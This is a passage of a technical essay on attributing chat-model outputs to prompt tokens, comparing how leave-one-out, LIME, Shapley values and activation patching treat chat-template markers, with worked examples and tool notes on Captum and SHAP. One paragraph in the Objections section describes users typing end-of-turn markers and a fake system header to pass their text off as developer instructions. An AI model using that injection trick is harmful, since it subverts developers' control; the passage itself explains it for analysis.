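With the usual chat template, the score was 0.786. When Zheng and colleagues joined instruction and response directly, with no template in training or testing, it fell to 0.0698, or about one recognizable word in fourteen. A plain template with the words "Question:" and "Answer:" preserved the robustness without any of the special markers. The chat template was also not enough on its own. In another version, they cut ordinary responses in two and presented the halves as a user's message and a reply. The score was only 0.181, although this version kept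 all the markers and changed only the text around them to a single continuous passage.

Their explanation is that all these models take the strange splits for spelling mistakes. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B repeated oddly split words correctly in 92.0% of cases, but it picked out the real misspelling from a pair only 55.8% of the time, little better than chance. The base model's results were similar. A base model continues text in the style it finds, mistakes included, whereas a chat model has learned that a new turn begins after the boundary and that its reply needn't resemble the message.

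This suggests that the boundary matters more than the particular tokens that mark it, at least during training. But a trained model may depend heavily on the markers it has learned, as Hugging Face's warning about wrong control tokens implies. The experiment changed the template in both training and testing, so it doesn't show what would happen if an analyst deleted one marker from a trained model.

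It also points to a problem with scoring markers one by one. If either the end-of-turn token or the assistant header is enough to signal the boundary, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, as it does for any two interchangeable parts. If the model needs both, as in the gating example, each gets full credit. The boundary is equally important in both cases, but an analyst who looks only at the individual scores would draw opposite conclusions about its importance.

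### Template tokens as carriers of content

A token without meaning of its own can still pick up information from the words before it. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives early evidence of this, mostly from models without instruction tuning. Each prompt contained an instruction, four solved examples and a new case for the model to classify. In a news task, "Article:" came before each text and "Answer:" before each category. The paper calls these labels template tokens. Developers type them, so they aren't chat-template formatting tokens, but they serve a similar purpose to role names.

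Bai and colleagues divided the tokens in the solved examples into template tokens, stopwords (words such as "the" and "of", plus punctuation) and content tokens. They removed each group in two ways. In one experiment, the model processed the complete prompt, but the new case couldn't attend to tokens from that group. In the other, they deleted the group from the prompt, so no other token could attend to it either. Both experiments kept the category names of the solved examples available. The table gives the average accuracy over six classification datasets when they removed the content tokens.

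| Model | Complete prompt | Content hidden from the new case | Content deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 70.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% |

Hiding the content made almost no difference, while deleting it lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. Bai and colleagues conclude that the template tokens and stopwords had already taken up information from the content, which the model then used. Hiding the template tokens instead of the content reduced Llama 33B's accuracy from 81.6% to 48.9%. However, I expect some of the gap between hiding and deleting the content to have a simpler cause. Deletion leaves a string of labels and loose prepositions, which could itself confuse a model.

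Deleting the template tokens reduced accuracy to 0% for every model and task, but restoring only the last one returned it to its original level. The drop therefore seems to reflect a missing cue to answer more than a loss of stored content. The wording of the labels also mattered. When Bai and colleagues replaced them with random strings, using the same strings in every example, Llama 33B still reached 68.2%, while Llama 7B fell to 15.5%.

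The hiding experiments gave similar results for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat, except on a dataset of questions. Bai and colleagues suspect that in those questions, words like "who" and "when" play the same role as template tokens. All of the prompts in these experiments contained solved examples, and the researchers caution that the findings may not apply to prompts without them, such as "Name the capital of France".

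In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) showed that a formatting token in a chat can carry information about the prompt. They found directions in the internal vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, that correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" or "proud", and measured these at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The values there depended on the user's message. For example, when a message mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, they changed with the dose even though the rest of the wording stayed the same. The values at the colon also predicted those on the reply, but that doesn't establish that the colon influences the reply. When Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion directions affect the model's preferences between activities, they intervened on the words that described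 the activities and not on the colon.

#### The swap experiment in an image generator

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* tested directly whether template tokens carry content, and at first found very little in them. In the image generator it studies, a language model encodes the templated prompt as a series of vectors, and a second network turns these into an image. Combining the content vectors from one prompt with the template vectors from another produced an image that still showed what the first prompt described, with only minor changes.

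A further test replaced the template vectors with their average over 100 prompts, which removes most prompt-specific information. On 40 new prompts, the resulting images had a median similarity to the originals of 0.99 and a mean of 0.93. The mean is lower because a few images changed drastically, showing a different object or the wrong number of objects. Stronger guidance toward the prompt, a standard setting in image generators, largely corrected these images.

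The swap tested only the vectors that leave the language model, so its result does not necessarily contradict what Bai and colleagues found, though the two look like opposites. Later, inside the image network, the same template tokens come to hold the object's identity, which they get from the developing image rather than the prompt. When the experiment stopped them from attending to the prompt's words, the apple remained in the picture, but when it stopped them from attending to the image, the apple disappeared within the first two blocks. A token can therefore carry almost no information at one stage and a lot at another. The two studies also concern different information, since the labels in a few-shot prompt may store what the task is, while the swap tested for the object in a single description.

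#### Why carrying does not settle the matter

Evidence that template tokens carry content from other words may be a weaker reason to score them than it seems, because perturbation methods already count that content in the scores of the words it came from. If an analyst deletes "France" and leaves the template in place, the template tokens can no longer carry any information from "France", so the word's score includes whatever influence it has through them.

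Deleting the marker gives a less useful score because it removes both the stored information and the boundary, and the score can't be used to tell which mattered. The argument that an analyst may hide the cause by leaving formatting tokens unscored is strongest where the template adds something of its own, such as a role name or a default system message, and much weaker where a marker only passes on what the user wrote.

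### Necessary, carrying or deciding

A formatting token can matter because the model can't give any sensible answer without it, because it holds information about this prompt, or because it makes the model favor one answer over another. A single deletion score doesn't distinguish these cases. The following tests do, using the prompt about France and a second prompt about Italy.

| Property of the token | Test | Result if the token has the property |
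|---|---|---|
| necessary for any answer | delete it | all capitals become less probable, while the odds between them stay about the same |
| carries information about this prompt | try to predict the country from the token's internal vector | the prediction works on new prompts |
| decides between two answers | replace its vector with the one from the Italy prompt | the odds shift from Paris toward Rome |

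The last test is known as activation patching. The analyst can't do it by exchanging the markers themselves, because both prompts contain the same ones. Instead, the analyst runs the model on the Italy prompt, saves the marker's vector at one layer, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the France prompt. Let $d(x) = \log P(\text{Paris} \mid x) - \log P(\text{Rome} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the France prompt and $x'$ is the Italy prompt. If $x_{m,\ell}$ stands for the France run with the vector of marker $m$ replaced at layer $\ell$, the effect of the swap is

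$$s_{m,\ell} = \frac{d(x) - d(x_{m,\ell})}{d(x) - d(x')}.$$

A value of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it moved the odds all the way to those of the Italy prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d$ is 6 for the France prompt and −6 for the Italy prompt. If swapping the end-of-turn token's vector lowers $d$ from 6 to 5.4, the effect is 0.6/12 = 0.05. That token could still have the highest deletion score in the prompt, in which case it would be necessary but have almost no influence on which answer the model gives.

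Swapping a token's vector between prompts can fail to show that the token is necessary. The clearest case is the start-of-text token, whose vectors are the same in every prompt, so swapping them has no effect even if the token is necessary.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) swapped vectors between prompts at every token and every layer of a model that takes both images and text. Swaps before the word for a shape never changed the answer. After that word, no single token had an effect until a later colon. Swapping the colon's vector at layer 24 transferred an intermediate result, which the paper calls a pointer, in 78.6% of cases. From layer 30 on, the same swap transferred the other prompt's answer.

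These results also show two ways to misread a swap. First, the information between the shape word and the colon was spread over several tokens, so swapping them one at a time missed it. An analyst should therefore also swap all of the markers together. Second, the final vector of the prompt's last token determines the first token of the reply, so swapping that token's vector in a late enough layer will replace "Paris" with "Rome" whatever the token is. An effect in the middle layers is more informative, but even then it may only show that the marker passes on the word "Italy".

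To find out whether a marker has an influence of its own, the analyst has to change the marker and leave the messages alone, for example by relabeling a system message as a user message. If the odds between two answers shift, the change of role name caused the difference. No study appears to have compared such swaps with perturbation scores for the markers of an ordinary chat prompt, so it's unclear how often a marker with a high score has any influence of its own.

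### When template scores are the right object

Some questions are about the template itself. A developer whose model ignores the system message or continues the user's question needs to find out which part of the prompt is responsible, and hiding the markers would defeat that purpose. Leave-one-out suits this task because it changes one marker at a time in an otherwise complete prompt. For instance, if the software has added the start-of-text token twice, the extra copy may well get a negative score, since Peng and colleagues found that repeated copies make a model's predictions worse. Deleting the whole boundary is also useful, in case several markers can stand in for each other.

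Another good use is comparing templates, where the natural unit is the whole template. The analyst keeps the messages the same, changes the template around them and measures the difference over many prompts. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* by testing whether models could find one sentence in a long, irrelevant text. They ran 400 tests on each of several chat models, with and without the role markers. Removing the markers reduced the errors. Llama 2 13B Chat recovered 92.1% of the keywords with its template and 95.8% without it.

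Wang and colleagues also found that the template shifts some of the model's attention away from the user's text. When they increased attention to that text in Llama 2 13B Chat, recall rose to 93.8%, closing about half the gap between the results with and without the template. But the same change slightly lowered the model's score on a reading task that also requires arithmetic, from 46.2 to 45.8.

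On this retrieval test, the template as a whole would probably get a negative score for the correct answer, whereas the models that Zheng and colleagues trained without a template could barely spell. The tasks and the training differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a template's importance as a fixed property of the model. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* that refusal behavior can also depend on the template. Developers choosing between templates therefore have to compare them on the kinds of requests the model will receive.

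## The case for holding formatting tokens fixed

Someone who asks why a chat model answered "Paris" usually wants to know which part of the message was responsible. The ten formatting tokens around the message about France would surround any other message too. Similarly, a fire investigator blames a cigarette rather than the oxygen the fire also needed, because the oxygen was present on days without a fire. On this view, the template is a background condition, and only the message contains candidate causes. An analyst who accepts this keeps every formatting token in every perturbed prompt and gives none of them a score.

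Formally, this means scoring a slightly different quantity. Let $F$ be the set of formatting tokens and $C$ the set of content tokens. For any subset $S$ of $C$, define

$$v_F(S) = v(S \cup F).$$

Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value then work as before, with $v_F$ in place of $v$ and only the tokens in $C$ as players. The Shapley values now add up to $v(N) - v(F)$, which is how much the message adds to the log-probability of the reply once the template is in place. Here $v(F)$ is the log-probability of the reply when the template encloses an empty message.

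In the gating example, four necessary formatting tokens received 80% of the credit under all three methods. With those four held fixed, all three methods give word a its 3 and word b its 1. Every perturbed prompt also keeps its assistant header, so the model is less likely to continue the question instead of answering it. Fixing the formatting tokens reduces the France prompt from fifteen players to five, so an exact Shapley calculation takes 32 runs instead of 32,768, and LIME with 512 samples would use each of the 32 possible prompts about sixteen times.

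Holding the template fixed does not remove gaps inside the message, though. "Name the of France" is still a strange message for a chat model, and an empty message is stranger. The model might well respond to an empty message with a greeting.

### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* applies this approach on a large scale. It tests whether a model's explanation of an answer relies on the same parts of the prompt as the answer itself. Its dataset, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, covers more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct each chose an answer to a question and then wrote five explanations for it. LIME scored the prompt's tokens six times per question, once for the answer and once for each explanation. Each run used 500 perturbed prompts, with the padding token as the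 placeholder.

The researchers kept a skip list of tokens that should receive no score. It contained the start-of-text token, the two markers around a role name, the end-of-turn token, a newline marker and an arrow symbol that they describe as a common tokenizer artifact. They wanted to exclude tokens without semantic content and to reduce noise. The listed tokens stayed in place in all 500 perturbed prompts, and the researchers also left them out when comparing the scores for an answer with those for its explanations.

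Leaving formatting tokens out of the comparison could greatly change how similar the answer and explanation appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two words score 3 and 1 for the answer but 1 and 3 for the explanation. The rankings are opposite, so their rank correlation is −1, and the cosine similarity of the scores is 0.6. Including an end-of-turn token that scores 10 both times raises the rank correlation to 0.5 and the cosine similarity to 0.96. The explanation would then seem to match the answer mostly because both are replies in a chat.

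The study reports no scores computed without the skip list, so it shows that holding formatting fixed is feasible for tens of thousands of questions, but not that it improves the scores. The study is also inconsistent about punctuation. Two passages include punctuation among the excluded tokens, but according to the appendix with the actual list, the main experiments kept it because it might reflect how the model reasons. The appendix is more specific and is probably right.

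The list may also have left part of the template unfixed. It includes the markers around the role names but not the names "user" and "assistant" themselves. The paper prints only the text of its prompts, so it's unclear what template surrounded them. If it was Llama's usual one, and LIME kept each token with probability one half, three out of four perturbed prompts lacked at least one role name. The blank lines after the headers may have been perturbed too, because Llama 3's vocabulary stores two consecutive line breaks as a separate token, which a match on a single line break would miss.

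The researchers then fine-tuned the models, using the explanation whose scores best matched the answer's as the preferred example and the worst match as the rejected one. For the 8B model on one dataset, this raised the average rank correlation from 0.182 to 0.206. A mistake in the skip list could therefore also change which explanations the model is trained to prefer.

### How software keeps the template in place

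Captum, the library used in the study, offers two ways to hold parts of a prompt fixed. One is a skip list, which Captum's *Utilities* page recommends for special tokens and other tokens that don't interest the analyst. The Captum source code converts the listed tokens to their vocabulary IDs and treats every position whose token isn't on the list as a player. To build a perturbed prompt, it copies the original sequence and writes placeholders only into the players' positions, so the skipped tokens are present in every run.

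It's easy to apply the list in the wrong place. A Captum tutorial on Llama 2's chat model passes a skip list containing only the start-of-text token twice, once when defining the prompt and once when requesting the scores. According to the Captum source code, the second list removes tokens from the analyst's supplied reply and doesn't affect the prompt. An analyst who passes the list only when requesting scores will therefore still perturb the whole template. If the list includes line breaks, Captum will also delete them from the reply before scoring it. Captum's newer reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, no longer lists this second option.

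The other way is a fill-in template, a string with gaps for the players, like the sentence about Dave from Palm Coast. Its fixed text can include a chat template. The analyst can also supply a function that assembles the prompt, as the Captum tutorial does for a prompt with four sample movie reviews. The function puts the remaining reviews between a pair of instruction markers, and if none remain, it also drops the sentence that introduces them. Each perturbed prompt therefore still reads naturally, which a skip list can't ensure.

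Captum tokenizes the filled-in string again for each run. Llama's tokenizer adds a start-of-text token by default, so if the string already contains one from the chat template, every run will have two. Analysts should check for this before they trust the scores.

For gradient methods, Captum instead computes a score for every position and then discards the scores for those on its skip list. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also used one of these methods, Layer Integrated Gradients, so the same list probably had a different effect with it than with LIME. The two methods chose the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, the rate expected from choosing at random among five explanations. The treatment of formatting tokens may have contributed to this low agreement, but LIME and gradient methods differ in so many other ways that we can't infer from this result how much it did.

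The SHAP library for Shapley values hides parts of a text with a component called a masker. Its documentation lists four options for text (the tokenizer, the placeholder, whether to merge neighboring placeholders, and the output format), and none of them is a list of tokens to skip. The documentation doesn't mention special tokens that the tokenizer adds, and nothing in it suggests that the masker recognizes a chat template already written into the string. The description of the "invariants" method repeats the one for feature names, so it doesn't clarify whether the method identifies protected tokens. The analyst can find out what the masker protects by hiding everything and printing what remains.

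The masker can replace several consecutive hidden tokens with one placeholder, which is an ellipsis if the tokenizer has no mask token. If the masker protects no tokens, a single ellipsis could replace the last words of a question, the end-of-turn token and the whole assistant header.

A safer approach is to add the template after the masker has finished. SHAP accepts a custom function in place of a model, and SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* gives an example of one that tokenizes its own input. For a chat model, the function would take the user's message, put the template around it and return the log-probability of the original reply. The masker would then mask only the message. SHAP also has a routine that looks for special tokens at the beginning and end of a text, but it applies this to the model's output, not the prompt.

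Commercial chat services do something similar by default. The analyst submits a list of messages, and the service formats them. Modular, which makes software for running models on servers, documents a function that takes messages and optional tools and returns formatted text. Because the service adds the template after the analyst has altered the message, every perturbed prompt has a complete template.

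Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, designed a method for models that analysts can reach only through such a service. The method replaces a token with others that have similar vectors, samples several replies to the original and altered prompts, and tests whether replies to the two prompts differ more than repeated replies to the original do. In one example, a model's legal advice depends on the name of the person involved, which should be irrelevant. The method can replace only text that the analyst submits, so the markers a service adds can't be players.

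The drawback is that the analyst doesn't know exactly what the service holds fixed, which may include a hidden system message. The template may also change with the perturbation. For example, if the analyst deletes the developer's system message, the template may insert a default one, and the score would then measure the effect of replacing the message rather than removing it. If someone else runs the same model locally and scores every token, their Shapley values aren't comparable with the analyst's, even for the same message.

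### Why filtering afterwards can reverse the ranking

If an analyst perturbs every token and then leaves out the formatting tokens' scores, the words' scores still include their effects in prompts with a broken template. The published result would look the same as if the formatting tokens had been held fixed, because both methods report scores only for the words.

In this example, the message is "My cousin Paris wants to know the capital of France" and the reply is "Paris". Word a is "France", word b is the cousin's name, and T is the whole template, treated as a single player. The numbers are invented, and the scored quantity starts from zero with or without the template. With the template, the model answers the question, so "France" adds 3 to the scored quantity and the cousin's name adds 1. Without it, the model continues the text and is likely to mention the cousin again, so the name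 adds 5 and "France" adds nothing.

| Words present | Template present | Template absent |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "France" | 3 | 0 |
| cousin's name | 1 | 5 |
| both | 4 | 5 |

If the template is a player, it comes before "France" in half of all orders and after it in the other half. The Shapley value of "France" is therefore the average of its effects with and without the template, 3 and 0, which is 1.5. For the cousin's name, these effects are 1 and 5, so its value is 3. The template gets −0.5, and the three values sum to 4. If the analyst holds the template fixed, only the effects with the template count, so "France" gets 3 and the name gets 1.

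| Method | Template | "France" | Cousin's name | Template's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | filtered afterwards | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5, then dropped |
| Shapley value | held fixed | 3 | 1 | none |
| LIME, all patterns with equal weight | filtered afterwards | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5, then dropped |
| LIME, all patterns with equal weight | held fixed | 3 | 1 | none |
| Leave-one-out | filtered afterwards | 3 | 1 | −1, then dropped |
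| Leave-one-out | held fixed | 3 | 1 | none |

After filtering, the cousin's name ranks first under both LIME and the Shapley value, although "France" has more effect on the model in the actual chat. The template's score of −0.5 is small, so someone who looked at it before dropping it would probably not suspect a problem.

Splitting the template into its tokens makes the distortion worse. Suppose the template has ten tokens and the model stops answering if any one is missing. The whole template then precedes a given word in only one in eleven orderings. The Shapley value of "France" falls to 3/11, or about 0.27, while that of the cousin's name rises to (1 + 10 × 5)/11, or about 4.6.

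Leave-one-out gives words the same scores whether or not formatting tokens are held fixed, so holding them fixed only saves some runs. Filtering also preserves the ranking if the words have no effect without the template, as in the gating example, where it only shrinks their scores.

It's unclear how often the ranking reverses in real chat models. An analyst can check by running LIME or the Shapley calculation both ways on a few short prompts and comparing the word rankings. The phrase "excluded special tokens" covers both procedures, so a paper that uses either method and gives no further detail leaves out important information.

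### Objections

A fault in a fixed template can easily go unnoticed. If the software leaves out the assistant header, for example, every run has the same defect, and the scores look normal but accurately describe only how each word affects a prompt that nobody meant to send. Because templates can change what a model does, an analyst should compare the prompt the model received, token by token, with the one that the developer's own template produces. If they differ, scoring the original reply under the correct prompt takes one more run and shows how much the fault matters. This check answers the objection for open models, but with a commercial service the analyst usually can't see the formatted prompt and has to trust the provider.

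Skip lists can also exclude text the user wrote from attribution. Captum's list applies to a token wherever it appears, so a list that includes line breaks also covers those in a poem or a Python program. An arrow may be a formatting artifact in one prompt and part of a chemical equation in another. Leaving "user" off the list means the analyst perturbs part of the template, but including it excludes the first word of a message such as "user 4012 can't log in".

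The worst case for a skip list is a user message that contains the markers. Hugging Face tokenizers keep special tokens whole when they appear in a text, so a user who types an end-of-turn marker and a fake system header may produce real special tokens, unless other software removes them first. People try this to pass off their own text as the developer's instructions. If it works, the typed markers are among the main reasons for the reply, but a skip list would leave them without a score.

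These are good reasons not to identify formatting by the token's string, but they aren't reasons against holding the template fixed. Whether a line break is formatting depends on where it came from, which the analyst can tell from its position.

System messages are a harder case for the original argument. A developer may send the same system message with thousands of chats, so if constancy alone made something a background condition, the analyst would have to hold this message fixed too. The analyst would also have to hold fixed the instruction to choose the most plausible answer, which came with every question in the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. Neither could then be counted as a reason for a reply.

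A better criterion is whether the person asking could have written the text differently. A user can change only their own message, while a developer can also change the system message. Even a developer has little reason to change the end-of-turn token, because the model learned to rely on it. System messages are therefore content, and an analyst should normally score them. The analyst can still reasonably hold one fixed when a user asks about their own message, as long as the analyst says so. A default system message or a date inserted by the template should also count as content, since a developer could usually replace it.

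### Identifying formatting by position

For the France prompt, a list of special tokens would miss the role names at positions 3 and 13 and the blank lines at 5 and 15. If LIME keeps each of these four tokens with probability one half, only one perturbed prompt in sixteen has a complete template. The following procedure finds all ten formatting tokens and works for any chat template whose output the analyst can see.

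1. Format the messages with the same function that the deployed system uses, including the assistant header, and save the result as text.
2. Find out which characters belong to the messages. Searching for a message's text can go wrong, because a short message such as "user" also appears in the template. Instead, format the chat a second time with a unique dummy string in place of each message. The text around the dummies comes from the template. Put the real messages back in and check that the result matches the text from step 1. If it doesn't, the template has altered a message, perhaps by trimming spaces, and the boundaries need adjusting.
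3. Tokenize the text from step 1 once, with the automatic addition of special tokens switched off. Ask for the offsets, which give the first and last character of each token. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page explains that its "fast" tokenizers can match characters to tokens in this way. Some tokenizers return unusable offsets, and the Captum source code includes a workaround for tokens that start and end at the same character.
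4. Label each token by its position. A token inside a message is content, even if it is a line break or a special token that the user typed. A token outside all messages is formatting. A few tokens may contain characters from both, for instance when the template's line breaks merge with one at the start of a message. Hold these fixed and record them, since replacing them would damage the template.
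5. Decide what to do with system messages, dates and tool descriptions. Score them as content unless the question is only about the user's message.
6. Build the perturbed prompts from the token sequence and change only content positions. Captum's skip list can't do this, because it can't treat two copies of the same token differently. Its fill-in template can, with the chat template as the fixed text, although it tokenizes the prompt again each time. Captum also lets users define their own input types, which avoids the second tokenization.
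7. Before computing any scores, create a few dozen perturbed prompts and confirm that each contains every formatting token in its original order. Include the prompt with all content removed. For the France prompt, that should leave exactly ten tokens if absence means deletion, or the same ten plus five placeholders if it means replacement.

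## The case for scoring words, sentences and turns instead of tokens

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from its vocabulary, which need not match units of meaning. A rare surname may take up three tokens, and deleting the middle one leaves a different name. Similarly, deleting only the marker that closes a role header in a chat template leaves the header unclosed, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. An analyst can avoid such fragments by removing only whole words, sentences or turns.

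Larger units are also easier for readers to interpret. Rezaee and colleagues score sentences because, they argue, a token is ambiguous on its own and a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. This is a good argument about readers, but it is weaker for models, which may react to one word and ignore the rest of the sentence.

The practical argument for scoring larger units is that it takes fewer model runs. Leave-one-out on a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 2,001 runs. If those tokens form 100 sentences and the analyst scores the sentences instead, it takes 101.

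### Grouping changes the players

Suppose an analyst divides the prompt into groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$, with every token in exactly one group. Each group becomes a player, and for any set $J$ of groups the scored quantity is

$$v_G(J) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{j \in J} G_j\Bigr).$$

Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value then work as before, with $m$ players instead of $n$. Every prompt the model receives includes or omits each group as a whole. Grouping therefore changes which prompts the analyst runs, and adding up token scores afterwards can't reproduce the group scores.

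In the gating example, merging the four necessary formatting tokens into one player lowers their total Shapley value from 3.2 to 2. Word a adds 3 and word b adds 1. As separate players, the formatting tokens got 0.8 each. When they are merged into a single template, the template and word a split the bonus of 3 and get 1.5 each, while the template and word b split the bonus of 1 and get 0.5 each. The template's total is therefore 2.

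| Method | Formatting tokens | Template | Word a | Word b | Template's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | scored separately, then added up | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Shapley value | merged before scoring | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| LIME, all patterns with equal weight | scored separately, then added up | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 80% |
| LIME, all patterns with equal weight | merged before scoring | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
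| Leave-one-out | scored separately, then added up | 16 | 3 | 1 | 80% |
| Leave-one-out | merged before scoring | 4 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

The Shapley calculation credits the bonus of 3 to the last necessary player to join the prompt, because the bonus appears only then. With five separate players, the last to join is a formatting token in four out of five orders. Once the four formatting tokens are merged into one player, the template joins after word a in only half of all orders.

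After merging, the template gets half of the credit however many necessary tokens it contains, so adding another marker no longer raises its share, as it does with token scores. But half is still a lot for something that surrounds every message. The words' Shapley values also remain below the 3 and 1 that they get when the analyst holds the template fixed.

Scoring a group of tokens as one unit gives the same Shapley value as adding up the tokens' separate values if no effect depends on two or more of those tokens together with something outside the group. Ordinary phrases may come close to meeting this condition. Chat markers probably don't, because together they form a template that can change the effect of every word in the message.

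Adding token scores can also understate their combined effect. If either of two markers is enough to signal a boundary, removing just one changes little, so both leave-one-out scores are near zero, and so is their sum. Scoring the two markers as one unit, by removing them together, measures how much the reply depends on the boundary.

When tokens are scored as a group, opposite effects within the group cancel. Suppose a model labels the review "The room was lovely, but the food made us ill" as negative, and the first clause scores −2 and the second +2 (invented numbers). If their effects add, the whole sentence scores 0, the same as a sentence the model ignored. Adding the two clause scores also gives 0, but the analyst still has both numbers. Scoring a template as one group can hide a fault in the same way, for instance if a duplicated start-of-text token lowers the reply's probability while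 the other markers raise it.

### Sentences and phrases

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests linguistic units on news summaries and on answers drawn from a passage. Its method, MExGen, uses a grammatical parser to divide a text into sentences, phrases of up to about ten words, and single words. It scores the sentences first, splits a few of the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, then scores the resulting mix. MExGen perturbs the text by deleting units.

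The scores can come from leave-one-out, a local version of the Shapley value, or C-LIME, a variant of LIME that removes at most two or three units at once. C-LIME needs about five to ten runs per unit, while LIME by default uses thousands regardless of the number of units. MExGen doesn't score punctuation, system prompts or chat-template markers. In question answering, it doesn't score the question either.

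Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods by removing the highest-scoring units first, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measuring how far the result moved from the original reply. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because some models returned log-probabilities and others only text.

| Dataset | Model | MExGen with C-LIME | MExGen with leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
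|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (summaries) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM (summaries) | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM (summaries) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
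| SQuAD (questions) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP, a method in the SHAP library, divides the text into spans of tokens without a grammatical parser and gives every token in a span the same score. MExGen did better in seven of the eight cases, and even simple leave-one-out achieved most of the advantage. But PartitionSHAP also removes larger parts of the text at once, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from following sentence and phrase boundaries.

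Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared C-LIME with Captum's version of LIME, which helps to separate these factors because they gave Captum's version the same units and at least as many model runs. C-LIME was still clearly better, so removing only a few units at a time seems to matter by itself. They could run this comparison only for DistilBART on XSUM, since Captum needs log-probabilities and didn't support Flan-T5-Large. Neither comparison applies MExGen's algorithm to single tokens, which an analyst would need in order to choose between tokens and larger units.

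People's judgments were less clear. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, C-LIME and PartitionSHAP showed no statistically significant difference in preference or in how well people thought they explained the summary. For unit size, 56.2% preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases and 43.8% preferred sentences alone, which is also not a significant difference. This gives little support to the idea that readers benefit from one particular unit size. Readers' opinions are also weak evidence about faithfulness, because readers can't see what drives the model.

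Computing sentence scores can take much less compute than even a short series of removals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes a method called AT2. It uses how much each attention head attends to a source to predict the effect of removing that source. In training, AT2 hides random sets of tokens by stopping the model from attending to them, which leaves all positions unchanged. It does this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and learns one weight per attention head. Scoring a new reply then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, while methods that remove sources separately for each example need at least 32 passes for similar accuracy.

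AT2 scores a sentence by summing its tokens' scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* trained the method only on single tokens and found that it also worked well on sentences, which suggests that summing token scores may be a reasonable approximation for ordinary passages. The result provides little evidence about chat markers, because the experiments scored parts of a supplied text and of the model's own reasoning. AT2 also can't represent a gate between tokens, since its predicted effect of removing several tokens is always the sum of their separate effects.

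### Turns in a long conversation

An agent, a model that calls tools and acts over many turns, may base a reply on something it read twenty turns earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's assistant tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the preceding tool result, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The claim came from an earlier turn, in which the assistant had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance field from another tool result.

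Tokengeist follows such chains backwards. It starts from the claim, scores every earlier sentence, gives each turn the highest score among its sentences and keeps up to three turns. If the assistant wrote one of those turns, Tokengeist repeats the process with that turn as the text to explain. It stops at system and user messages. When it reaches a tool result, it goes straight to the assistant turn that called the tool.

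Scoring a turn by its highest sentence score avoids cancellation, but it can give a different result from removing the whole turn. If two sentences in a turn state the same fact, leave-one-out may score both near zero, so the turn also scores near zero. Removing the whole turn would show that the reply depended on it.

Even removing whole turns can miss the original source. If a user gives a date, the assistant repeats it, and a later reply uses it, deleting the user's message leaves the assistant's copy in the prompt. The reply may not change, so the user's message scores near zero. A leave-one-out score for a turn therefore measures what the turn adds beyond what the later turns already contain, including the assistant's summaries of it. Tracing the summary back separately, as Tokengeist does, recovers the missing link.

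Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations with 3,970 marked claims. On the longer conversations, the share of original sources found rose from 18% to 87% on average with two attention-based scorers. Most of their evidence comes from such scorers, but they also tried ContextCite, a LIME-style method that removes sentences. On the shorter conversations, backward tracing with ContextCite had F1 scores of 65.1 to 67.0 for the links between turns across four models, compared with 65.7 to 73.0 with average attention. F1 combines the share of predicted links that were correct with the share of correct links that were found, and is given here out of 100. ContextCite took about 23 seconds per claim, and attention took about 0.6.

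These figures measure agreement with reference graphs that other language models produced and human reviewers partly checked. The graphs record plausible sources of the information, which aren't necessarily the ones the model used. For the longer conversations, the main results also use one model's attention to explain text that another model wrote. The study is good evidence that tracing turn by turn finds likely sources, but it doesn't test whether removing a turn would change the reply.

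### Grouping the tokens of a chat template

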